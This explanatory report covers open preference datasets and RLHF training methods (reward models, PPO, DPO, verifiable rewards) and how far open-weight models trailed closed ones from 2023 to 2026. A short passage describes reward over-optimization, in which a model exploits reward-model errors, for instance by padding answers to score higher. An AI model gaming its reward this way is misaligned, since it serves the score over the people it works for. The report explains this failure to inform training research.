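# Open preference datasets and RLHF libraries as drivers of open-weight model capability

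## How preference training works and what an open release contains

Open preference datasets are public collections of prompts with competing answers, in which a person or a language model has marked the better answer. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) libraries are free programs for training a language model on such judgments. Since 2022, laboratories, universities and volunteers have released many of both. The best-known datasets include HH-RLHF, OpenAssistant and UltraFeedback, and the best-known libraries include TRL and OpenRLHF. A small team can use these releases to turn a language model downloaded from someone else into a chat assistant. Models such as Zephyr and Tülu were made this way.

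Over the same years, the capability gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones narrowed, though it seems to have stopped narrowing in early 2025. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, while people can use a closed model only through its developer's service. How much the released data and software contributed to narrowing the gap depends first on what preference training does to a model.

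### From base model to assistant

A language model starts as a base model, which its developer trains on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes GPT-3 as trained this way and attributes its untruthful and toxic output partly to this training objective.

Take the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." OpenAI used it to show the difference between GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT, and lecture slides from Linköping University (2024) reproduce both replies. GPT-3 produced more prompts of the same kind, beginning with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." As a prediction of text this is quite reasonable, since a request like that could easily sit in a list of similar requests. As an answer it is useless. (Newer base models are more flexible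 than this, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, because developers have improved the mix of text they train on.)

All training after this point is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers. For example, someone writes a short explanation of the moon landing for a child, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives each token of that explanation a higher probability. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. The amounts have grown since, and *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, used 939,344.

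After SFT the model answers the question, but not necessarily well. Nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer, a difficulty that Lambert puts at the center of the subject in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People can choose between two answers, though, and preference training uses those choices.

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected). For the moon prompt, the chosen answer might be InstructGPT's actual reply, which begins "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". The rejected answer might be an accurate paragraph about orbital rendezvous that is too hard for a six-year-old. The label records only which answer was judged better, so both may be good or both may be bad.

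Labelers can produce many pairs at a time by ranking several answers. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers at once, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. These judgments are noisy. Even though OpenAI had screened the labelers, any two of them agreed about 73% of the time. With AI feedback, a language model judges the answers instead.

### Training on a preference pair

In the original method the pairs first train a reward model. This is a language model with its output layer replaced, so that it returns one number for a prompt and an answer. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, write its loss, the quantity that training drives down, as

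$$L_R(\psi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D_R}\left[\log \sigma\left(R_\psi(x,y_c)-R_\psi(x,y_r)\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, all drawn from the preference dataset $D_R$. $R_\psi$ is the reward model's score, $\psi$ is the model's parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the pairs. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability that a labeler would prefer the chosen answer. Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point difference in favor of the chosen answer gives 73%. The loss is low when the reward model assigns a high probability to the choices the labelers made. Because the loss depends only on score differences, adding a constant to every score doesn't change it, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero.

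The language model then trains to earn high scores, under a constraint:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_\pi,\, y\sim\pi_\theta(y|x)}\left[R_\psi(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy from the end of SFT. The first term is the average score of the model's own answers to a set of prompts $D_\pi$, which need no labels. The second term subtracts a penalty for drifting from the reference model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

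Without the penalty, the model would exploit the reward model's mistakes. For example, if labelers tended to pick longer explanations of the moon landing, the reward model may give high scores to length itself, and a model that maximizes the score will ramble. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit this kind of over-optimization, but it is only a partial fix. *How RLHF works, part 2*, a 2024 Interconnects newsletter essay, argues that a model has enough parameters to change a great deal while still satisfying the constraint on the data where the developer measures it.

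OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, for this step. The model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This setup is quite complex because the trainer must generate text throughout training and keep an additional model to estimate the expected reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model and the fresh answers. It relies on a piece of algebra. The objective above has an exact solution for any reward function, and one can turn that solution around to express the reward in terms of the model $\pi^*$ that maximizes it:

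$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the rejected answer's reward from the chosen answer's. Substituting the result into the reward-model loss leaves a loss that contains only the language model and its reference:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D_R}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)}-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)\right]$$

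The left-hand logarithm measures how much more probable the chosen answer has become since training began, and the right-hand one does the same for the rejected answer. Training widens the difference between them, and $\beta$ converts that difference into units of reward.

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes a single training step. The software computes the probability of both answers under the frozen SFT model and under the model in training, evaluates the loss with $\beta = 0.1$, and updates the parameters. At the start the two models are identical, so the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is zero for both answers. The difference between the logarithms is therefore zero, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = -\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$.

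Now suppose that some way into training the log-probability of the simple moon explanation has risen by 2 relative to the reference model, while that of the orbital-rendezvous paragraph has fallen by 3. The simple answer is then about 7 times as probable as it was, and the difficult one about a twentieth as probable. The margin and the loss are

$$0.1 \times \left(2-(-3)\right) = 0.5, \qquad -\log \sigma(0.5) = -\log 0.622 = 0.474$$

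The next update pushes in the same direction, but more weakly. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin has shrunk in size from 0.5 at the start to 0.378 here, so pairs that the model already separates well count for less. DPO rewards the gap between the answers, so the chosen answer may become less probable during training. If its log-probability had fallen by 1 and the rejected answer's by 6, the margin would again be 0.5 and the loss would be the same.

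Preference training depends on the SFT stage before it. When Tunstall and colleagues applied DPO to a base model without SFT, the model learned nothing from the feedback and scored very poorly on chat tests.

DPO takes far less compute than PPO. In a comparison by Lambert and colleagues, a PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines and a DPO run about 4 hours on one. But DPO may produce weaker models, because it learns from a fixed set of answers and never generates new ones. Ivison and colleagues found that models trained with PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across five datasets. Lambert and colleagues trained their final models with a variant of DPO that divides each log-probability term by the length of the answer, which helps reduce the bias toward long answers.

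### Rewards that a program can check

When answers are either right or wrong, a developer can replace the reward model with a program that checks them. Lambert and colleagues named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and used it as the last stage of Tülu 3, after SFT and DPO. The objective keeps its KL penalty, but a function $v(x,y)$ replaces the learned score $R_\psi(x,y)$. This function returns a fixed number (10 in their runs) if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails.

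The moon prompt has no single right answer, so a program cannot grade the full response. A developer can make part of it checkable by adding an instruction such as "your answer should contain exactly 3 paragraphs". The program then counts the paragraphs and gives a reward of 10 if there are three and 0 otherwise. It does not check whether a child would understand the answer, so the model still relies on what it learned from preference pairs for that. About half of the roughly 30,000 RLVR prompts for Tülu 3 included constraints like this. The rest were mathematics problems, where the program compares the final answer with the known solution.

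### Weights, data, code and recipe

A developer who publishes a model may release up to four things. The weights let others run the model and train it further. The data are the example answers, preference pairs and checkable prompts the model learned from. The code is the software used for training. The recipe specifies the order of the training stages, the mixture of data in each, the settings, and ideally the attempts that failed.

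Training settings can determine whether a preference dataset improves a model or makes it worse. Lambert and colleagues trained an early version of their model on UltraFeedback with length-normalized DPO, using various settings. Two of the runs differed only in the number of passes over the data. One pass raised the average test score from 55.7 to 57.3, while three passes lowered it to 53.4. A team with the same weights, data and code that tried only three passes could have concluded that the dataset was harmful.

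A model is open-weight if its weights are published. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and recipe. Tülu 3 meets the second definition only for its post-training. Lambert and colleagues call it fully open, and they published everything from their own work, including the model after each stage. But they started from Llama 3.1, an open-weight base model by Meta, and their release contains none of the text on which Meta pretrained it.

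### Who judges the answers in a chat benchmark

Claims about what open post-training achieves often rest on three measures of chat quality. All of them record somebody's preference, and the somebody differs.

MT-Bench has 160 questions in eight areas, including writing, mathematics and coding. The model answers a question and then a follow-up, GPT-4 grades each reply from 1 to 10, and the score is the mean grade. Zephyr, with 7 billion parameters, scored 7.34, while Meta's Llama 2 Chat, with 70 billion, scored 6.86. Tunstall and colleagues report that Zephyr was still much worse than closed models in mathematics and coding. GPT-4 also supplied the preference labels in Zephyr's training data, so part of Zephyr's score may reflect GPT-4's own bias, which Interconnects describes as a known bias toward long answers and a style like GPT-4's.

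AlpacaEval tests a model on 805 single-turn questions. A language model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. In the first version, the judge was GPT-4 and the baseline was text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Developers soon found that longer answers won more often, so AlpacaEval 2 reports a win rate corrected for length. Scores from the two versions are not comparable. Zephyr scored 90.6% on the first version, while Lambert and colleagues measured 33.4% on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a newer model ten times Zephyr's size.

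Chatbot Arena relies on human judges. A visitor enters a prompt, two models answer anonymously, and the visitor votes for one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which only the difference between two ratings has meaning. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes. Arena is harder to game than the automatic tests because its prompts are new and it has many voters, but it still measures what visitors like. Meta's Llama 3 Instruct models did extremely well there in 2024, and according to Interconnects, the accepted explanation was that they had a more fun personality.

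A model can improve on AlpacaEval 2 without improving on GSM8K and MATH, which consist of mathematics problems with fixed answers, or on IFEval, which checks whether an answer obeys constraints such as a minimum length. A claim that open-weight models have "caught up" therefore means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

### What the releases would have to explain

Researchers can easily measure what training on an open dataset adds by testing a model before and after. That comparison doesn't show what the dataset's release added, because a developer without UltraFeedback might have hired labelers or used GPT-4 to generate its own labels, and a developer without TRL might have written the software in-house. Base models also improved independently of these releases. When Lambert and colleagues applied the same SFT data to two base models of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B scored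 31.5 on MATH and Qwen 2.5 7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 49.4.

Outsiders also cannot look up what data the strongest models were trained on. According to Lambert and colleagues, none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Arena had public post-training data on November 20, 2024. Any estimate of the effect has to compare what open-weight models can do now with what they could do if nobody had released these datasets and libraries.

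## How far open-weight models trail closed ones, and when the gap narrowed

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by counting the months since closed models first reached the level of today's best open-weight models. Estimates of this lag published in 2026 range from about 3 to 10 months. Much of the variation comes from which tests researchers use and how they decide that one model has caught up with another.

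### Computing a lag

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a closed model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It was the first model to pass certain scores on several benchmarks. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that passed several of the same scores. R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, so open-weight models trailed by 4.3 months at those scores.

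In general, for a score $s$ on some benchmark,

$$L(s) = t_{\text{open}}(s) - t_{\text{closed}}(s)$$

where $t_{\text{open}}(s)$ is the release date of the first open-weight model to reach $s$ and $t_{\text{closed}}(s)$ is that of the first closed model. Analysts repeat this at many scores, for example every 5 percentage points, because the same model can give quite different lags at different scores. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot, produced one lag of about ten months because it was the first open-weight model to pass a score that closed models had passed ten months before. At its best scores it was closer to the frontier than that.

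The 4.3-month gap can be dated in two ways. The backward-looking measure assigns it to January 2025, when R1 came out, and shows how old a closed model the best open-weight model can now match. The forward-looking measure assigns it to September 2024, when o1-preview came out, and shows how long that model kept its lead. People often care more about when they will be able to download a model as good as today's best closed one, but nobody can measure that forward-looking gap until an open-weight model catches up.

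Forward-looking figures for recent months are also biased. Suppose closed models passed ten new scores in January and open-weight models had matched five by June. The January average would include only those five quick cases, so it would understate the lag. Backward-looking figures don't have this problem, so analysts can compare the current one with earlier ones.

### Epoch AI's series

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has published the best-known estimates of the gap. An early comparison, last updated in February 2025, used individual benchmarks and did not estimate the lag in months. OpenAI's o1 beat Microsoft's Phi-4, then the best downloadable model, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and by 29 on MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems).

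The later editions use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5 scores 150. In October 2025, Epoch AI plotted the best closed and open-weight scores over time and measured how much later open-weight models reached each score. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The headline rounded the average to 3.

The lag has varied widely around that average. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release. It scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, but Epoch counted them as level because the difference was within the index's margin of error. The gap closed in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which was on par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It reopened in September, when OpenAI released o1-mini.

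The next edition, from May 2026, reported an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points. Epoch AI had changed the method. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it resampled its benchmark results many times and recomputed the index each time. It considered the open-weight model to have plausibly caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples.

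This rule is generous. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the lag rose from four months to six. The eight-point gap also suggests a lag longer than four months, since it is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Under the stricter rule, the lag grows by a day every day and drops only when somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 on its release on April 20, 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was already at least five months behind. If no better open-weight model had appeared by May 28, the lag would have been at least six months by then.

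The two editions don't establish a trend, although Epoch describes the four-month lag in May as slightly more than the October figure. The October average covers January 2023 to October 2025, while the May average covers five months. One edition averages over scores and the other over days. Epoch also refitted the index between the two editions, which raised the score of OpenAI's o3 from about 144 to about 147. Four months is also within the October confidence interval.

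Epoch says its May estimate could be too low because leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, and because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones.

### Public and private benchmarks

The questions in a private benchmark are not publicly accessible, so it is harder for developers to train on them, deliberately or by accident. In spring 2026, independent analysts compared the lag on 8 private and 9 public benchmarks, using the threshold method, backward-looking dates and about 110 data points. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. The lag on both types was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

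The difference probably arises because developers of open-weight models train on material close to the public tests, or fail to filter the tests out of their training data. The analysts suspect that something similar happens to a lesser extent with private benchmarks, since developers train models on the kinds of task that benchmarks tend to contain. If so, the lag on real work would be longer than 8 to 10 months. The analysts present this as speculation, and their data cannot test it.

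The private figure has problems of its own, and several of them would make it too high:

- People who run private tests often avoid sending their questions to the developer, so they use open-weight models through third-party hosts. A host may run the model badly without anyone noticing. This lowers open-weight scores, mostly on private benchmarks.
- The first model to cross a threshold is often one that had a lucky run (a "winner's curse"). Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models get more chances at an early lucky crossing.
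- Some of the private benchmarks are not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the organizers of the ARC-AGI puzzles send their questions to closed models through the developers' services. Either could raise closed scores.

The evidence for the early part of the curve is even weaker. Developers reported many of the 2023 and 2024 scores themselves, including about 70% of those on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. Most benchmarks also leave out some important models, so Claude Opus 4.7 judged for each threshold whether the first recorded crossing was plausibly the real one. The analysts overruled it in some cases, always to accept a data point it had rejected.

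The public and private sets have no benchmark in common, yet they follow nearly the same path over time. That makes the turning point in early 2025 more credible than either set would alone. The size of the lag is less certain, because the two sets' estimates differ by almost a factor of two.

### Cyber tasks and the newest figures

Several groups have measured the lag in hacking ability separately, because closed developers can monitor and block misuse, while nobody can recall downloaded weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against computer networks, it got as far as Claude Opus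 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulated networks.

The same institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag on cyber tasks therefore shrank during the period when the lag in the 17-benchmark comparison grew.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, matched the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier. AISI used different tests and models, so this finding does not necessarily reverse its result. AISI had also cautioned that its figure could not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive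 cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, Lyptus Research put the cyber lag at about 5.7 months. The length of hacking task that models can complete has also been doubling every 5.7 months, so open-weight models on that trend manage tasks about half as long as closed ones do.

Broader tests show similar lags. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

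Whether the lag is shrinking depends heavily on the index used. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) uses data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. On the company's headline Intelligence Index, the lag had been shrinking since summer 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on December 3, 2026. Dborin did not take the title seriously. When he repeated the calculation on 18 separate benchmarks from the same company, the average lag was almost flat, at just under 5 months throughout.

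Raschka (2026) published a measurement that day in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was still 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model with the 93-day lag, looks much further behind in points. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from late 2026, gives it 47 on the Intelligence Index and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, 65. When closed models improve quickly, a lag of a few months can mean a large gap in points. Artificial Analysis had also just changed its method, partly by adding tests on which Chinese models do worse. The same article cites Mozilla's September estimate of a three-to-six-month lag, and a warning that the lag could reach nine months if Chinese developers lose access to chips and to the outputs of closed models.

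Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, rightly object to comparing models from all years on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is useful only for models from a particular period. A school mathematics test could separate models in 2023, but it can no longer measure the gap once open and closed models both score near the maximum. A hard agent test from 2026 is no use for comparing the models of 2023, which all score close to zero on it. They add that R1 did no economically valuable work despite the attention it got, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay closed developers for.

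Together, these measurements suggest that open-weight models trailed closed ones by roughly 4 to 7 months on most tests in 2026, and by perhaps 8 to 10 months on tests that developers could not prepare for. They do not show the gap narrowing steadily since early 2025. The clearest narrowing came earlier, when the gap fell from the 14 months DeepSeek-V2 took to match GPT-4 to near parity in summer 2024.

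### Which open-weight models led

The table shows the gap in points on Epoch AI's ECI. It lists the clearer cases of a new model taking the lead among open-weight models, each beside a leading closed model of the time. Scores for the two mid-2024 models come from the October 2025 edition, and the rest come from the May 2026 edition. Individual scores are uncertain by several points, so a difference of one or two means little.

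| Released | Open-weight model | Developer | ECI | Leading closed model | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 70B | Meta (US) | 113.1 | GPT-4, 126.0 | 13 |
| November 2023 | Yi-34B | 01.AI (China) | 117.4 | GPT-4, 126.0 | 9 |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek (China) | 125 | Claude 3 Opus, 126.8 | 2 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 128.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | 2 |
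| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek (China) | 133.1 | o1, 142.8 | 10 |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | DeepSeek (China) | 142.2 | o3, 147.3 | 5 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B (thinking) | Alibaba (China) | 145.8 | Grok 4, 147.4 | 2 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | 146.5 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.5 | 7 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot (China) | 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | 6 |
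| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot (China) | 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | 6 |

Open-weight models nearly closed the gap in the year to July 2024. OpenAI's reasoning models reopened it that autumn, and the original R1 followed in January 2025. The gap was small again in July 2025, before GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro widened it. The 17-benchmark comparison differs slightly, putting the low point at January 2025, but in both accounts the gap was wider in spring 2026 than at its narrowest.

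After April 2026 the lead changed hands quickly. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in late July. It scored about as well on the Intelligence Index as GPT-5.5, a closed model from April, according to @IT's Japanese trade-press article *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. It ranked only tenth on the Vals Index, a more practical test of agents. By December Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading Chinese model on the Intelligence Index.

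GLM-5.3's lag is harder to measure because Z.ai announced the model on August 14 (noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026) but held back the weights to complete safety work (Abdullahi, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). The lag is shorter if measured by the announcement date than by the date anyone could download the model. @IT reports that delays between announcement and release have become longer overall, so the choice of date affects recent figures more than older ones.

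Since December 2024, every leading open-weight model in the table has come from China. Excluding all other open-weight models from the 17-benchmark analysis barely changed the results from July 2024 onward. For earlier dates, the exclusion made the lag notably longer, because Meta's models had been the strongest open-weight ones.

### The dates of the preference datasets

Anthropic released HH-RLHF in April 2022. The OpenAssistant volunteers published their conversations in April 2023, and UltraFeedback followed in autumn 2023, in time to be used in training Zephyr. The Allen Institute for AI released the preference data for Tülu 3 in November 2024.

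Llama 2 came out 15 months after HH-RLHF and still trailed GPT-4 by 13 points, so releasing a large preference dataset was not enough by itself to bring open-weight models close to GPT-4. The dataset could still be useful, since DPO, a method that needs less compute, appeared only in 2023.

UltraFeedback fits the timing better. The gap shrank from 9 points to 2 in the eight months after Yi-34B's release, while small teams were training on UltraFeedback with DPO. But base models were also changing. Epoch estimates that Meta used about 47 times as much computation to train Llama 3.1 405B as it had used for Llama 2 70B a year earlier. The timing alone is not enough to tell how much of the narrowing came from better post-training and how much from a much larger base model, or whether Meta or DeepSeek used UltraFeedback at all.

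After January 2025, the lag stopped shrinking on most broad measures, even though all of these datasets remained available, along with the newly released Tülu 3 data. This is evidence against a simple account in which more open data means a smaller gap. Perhaps the datasets had already contributed what they could, or perhaps open-weight models would have fallen further behind without them; the timing is consistent with either explanation.

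It is also hard to judge a public release such as UltraFeedback by the lag, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can download it as easily as anyone else. A dataset that improved open-weight and closed models equally would not change the gap in points, however large the improvement.

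## The datasets: who judged the answers and how

A preference dataset needs prompts, at least two answers to each, and someone or something to judge them. Anthropic paid crowdworkers to judge answers from its own models. OpenAssistant's volunteers both wrote and judged the answers. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) used GPT-4 as the judge, as have many later datasets. These choices affect what a model can learn from the data and who may legally use it.

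The table shows how five of the main datasets were made. All three human-labeled datasets have licenses that allow commercial use, according to *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues' paper on the Nvidia dataset of the same name.

| Dataset | Prompts | Answers | Judge | Size | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | Crowdworkers | Anthropic's models | Crowdworkers | Over 160,000 pairs | MIT |
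| OpenAssistant (2023) | Volunteers | Volunteers | Volunteers | Over 160,000 messages, about 18,000 pairs | Apache 2.0 |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | Six public datasets | 17 models | GPT-4 | 63,967 prompts, 340,025 pairs | OpenAI's terms limit commercial use |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | Mostly ShareGPT | Mostly Nvidia's models | About 1,000 paid annotators | 10,681 pairs | CC BY 4.0 |
| Tülu 3 mix (2024) | Public and machine-written prompts | 22 models and Tülu 3 itself | Mostly GPT-4o | 354,192 pairs | Permissive, but with GPT-4o labels |

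### Crowdworkers and volunteers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the project that produced HH-RLHF. A crowdworker received two model-written answers to the same prompt and picked one. Anthropic collected the helpfulness and harmlessness judgments separately. For the harmlessness data, workers also had to "red team" the model by writing prompts likely to draw a harmful answer, according to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper. Cui and colleagues count 118,263 helpfulness pairs in the dataset.

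Anthropic updated its assistant and its reward models about once a week with fresh judgments, so the workers kept seeing the mistakes of a recent model. A team that downloads HH-RLHF trains its own model on comparisons between answers that Anthropic's models gave in 2022, and nobody has judged that model's mistakes.

Both answers in an HH-RLHF pair came from the same family of models and are often very similar. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) measured the similarity by comparing vectors that represent each answer's meaning, and found many more near-duplicates in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback. Labelers are likely to choose more or less arbitrarily between two almost identical answers, and there is some evidence that they did. When Shen and colleagues deliberately reversed some of the labels, reward models trained on HH-RLHF lost confidence faster than those trained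 on UltraFeedback, which suggests that the HH-RLHF labels were already noisier. The near-duplicates themselves did little damage, though. For reward models with a billion parameters or more, training only on pairs with clearly different answers was hardly better than training on a random sample of the same size.

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) presents its dataset as an effort to democratize alignment research. Volunteers around the world wrote both sides of the conversations, in 35 languages, and judged competing replies. The dataset contains more than 10,000 conversation trees, in which a prompt can have several replies and each reply several continuations. Most of the 160,000 messages were not judged against an alternative, so the dataset yields far fewer preference pairs than HH-RLHF.

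People wrote the answers in OpenAssistant, so they are not copied from any company's model, but the writing is uneven. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on OpenAssistant alone and got a weak assistant, which they blamed on the inconsistent quality of the replies.

### One UltraFeedback prompt, four answers, one pair

Of UltraFeedback's 63,967 prompts, 20,000 came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared online. In one of these prompts, a user asks about the best time of day to take vitamin D supplements. Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, two collections of mostly machine-written instructions, supplied 10,000 prompts each. The rest came from FLAN, a large compilation of conventional language tasks, and from TruthfulQA and FalseQA, which test whether a model repeats falsehoods or accepts false premises.

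For each prompt, Cui and colleagues drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to small open-weight models such as Alpaca 7B. The pool included several sizes of the same model, so that a given writing style would not always go with good answers. Each model also received a randomly chosen instruction about how to behave, for example to admit uncertainty. The vitamin D question went to Falcon 40B Instruct, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B Chat and UltraLM 13B.

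GPT-4 then read all four answers together, scored each from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the instruction, and wrote a reason for each score. It did the same for truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Cui and colleagues print only the instruction-following scores for this prompt, so the other scores in the table are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Answer by | Instruction following (published) | Truthfulness (invented) | Honesty (invented) | Helpfulness (invented) | Mean |
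|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.75 |
| UltraLM 13B | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

GPT-4 marked down Falcon's two-sentence answer for lack of detail. It marked down its own answer for the same reason and gave full marks to the two longest answers. One prompt is weak evidence, but the scores are consistent with GPT-4's known bias toward long answers.

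For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues reduced four answers to one pair by taking the answer with the highest mean score as chosen and drawing the rejected one at random from those with lower means. With the scores above, Llama's answer is the chosen one. It leads by 1.25 points if the rejected answer is Falcon's, but by only 0.25 if it is GPT-4's, and the judge could easily have ranked those two the other way round. DPO treats both pairs alike because they don't include the scores, the written reasons or the other two answers.

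Four answers can also give six pairs, which would make 383,802 pairs across all the prompts. The published count is lower, at 340,025, presumably because some answers tied. The number of pairs is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from UltraFeedback. When Lambert and colleagues trained on sets of about 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs, all made from the same 64,000 prompts, the largest set worked about as well as the smallest, but adding new prompts did help.

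UltraFeedback also includes a second set of scores, which can conflict with the first. GPT-4 critiqued each answer separately and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the aspect scores and another on the overall scores. The two models did about equally well on three collections of human judgments. On a fourth, which neither model was trained on, the aspect-score model reached 65.2% accuracy and the overall-score model 62.0%. One likely reason is that GPT-4 scores more consistently when it rates competing answers side by side, as it did for the aspect scores.

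### Why GPT-4's labels count as distillation

In ordinary distillation, a developer trains a weaker model to reproduce a stronger model's answers. AI feedback transfers the stronger model's judgments instead. Suppose GPT-4 rates Llama's answer on vitamin D above Falcon's. A model trained on that pair becomes more likely to produce answers like Llama's and less likely to produce answers like Falcon's, even though GPT-4 wrote neither. Over tens of thousands of pairs, it learns GPT-4's preferences, including any mistakes GPT-4 makes consistently. UltraFeedback also involves ordinary distillation, because GPT-4 was one of the 17 models that wrote answers for it. OpenAI's models had the best average scores on every aspect, so many of the chosen answers are theirs.

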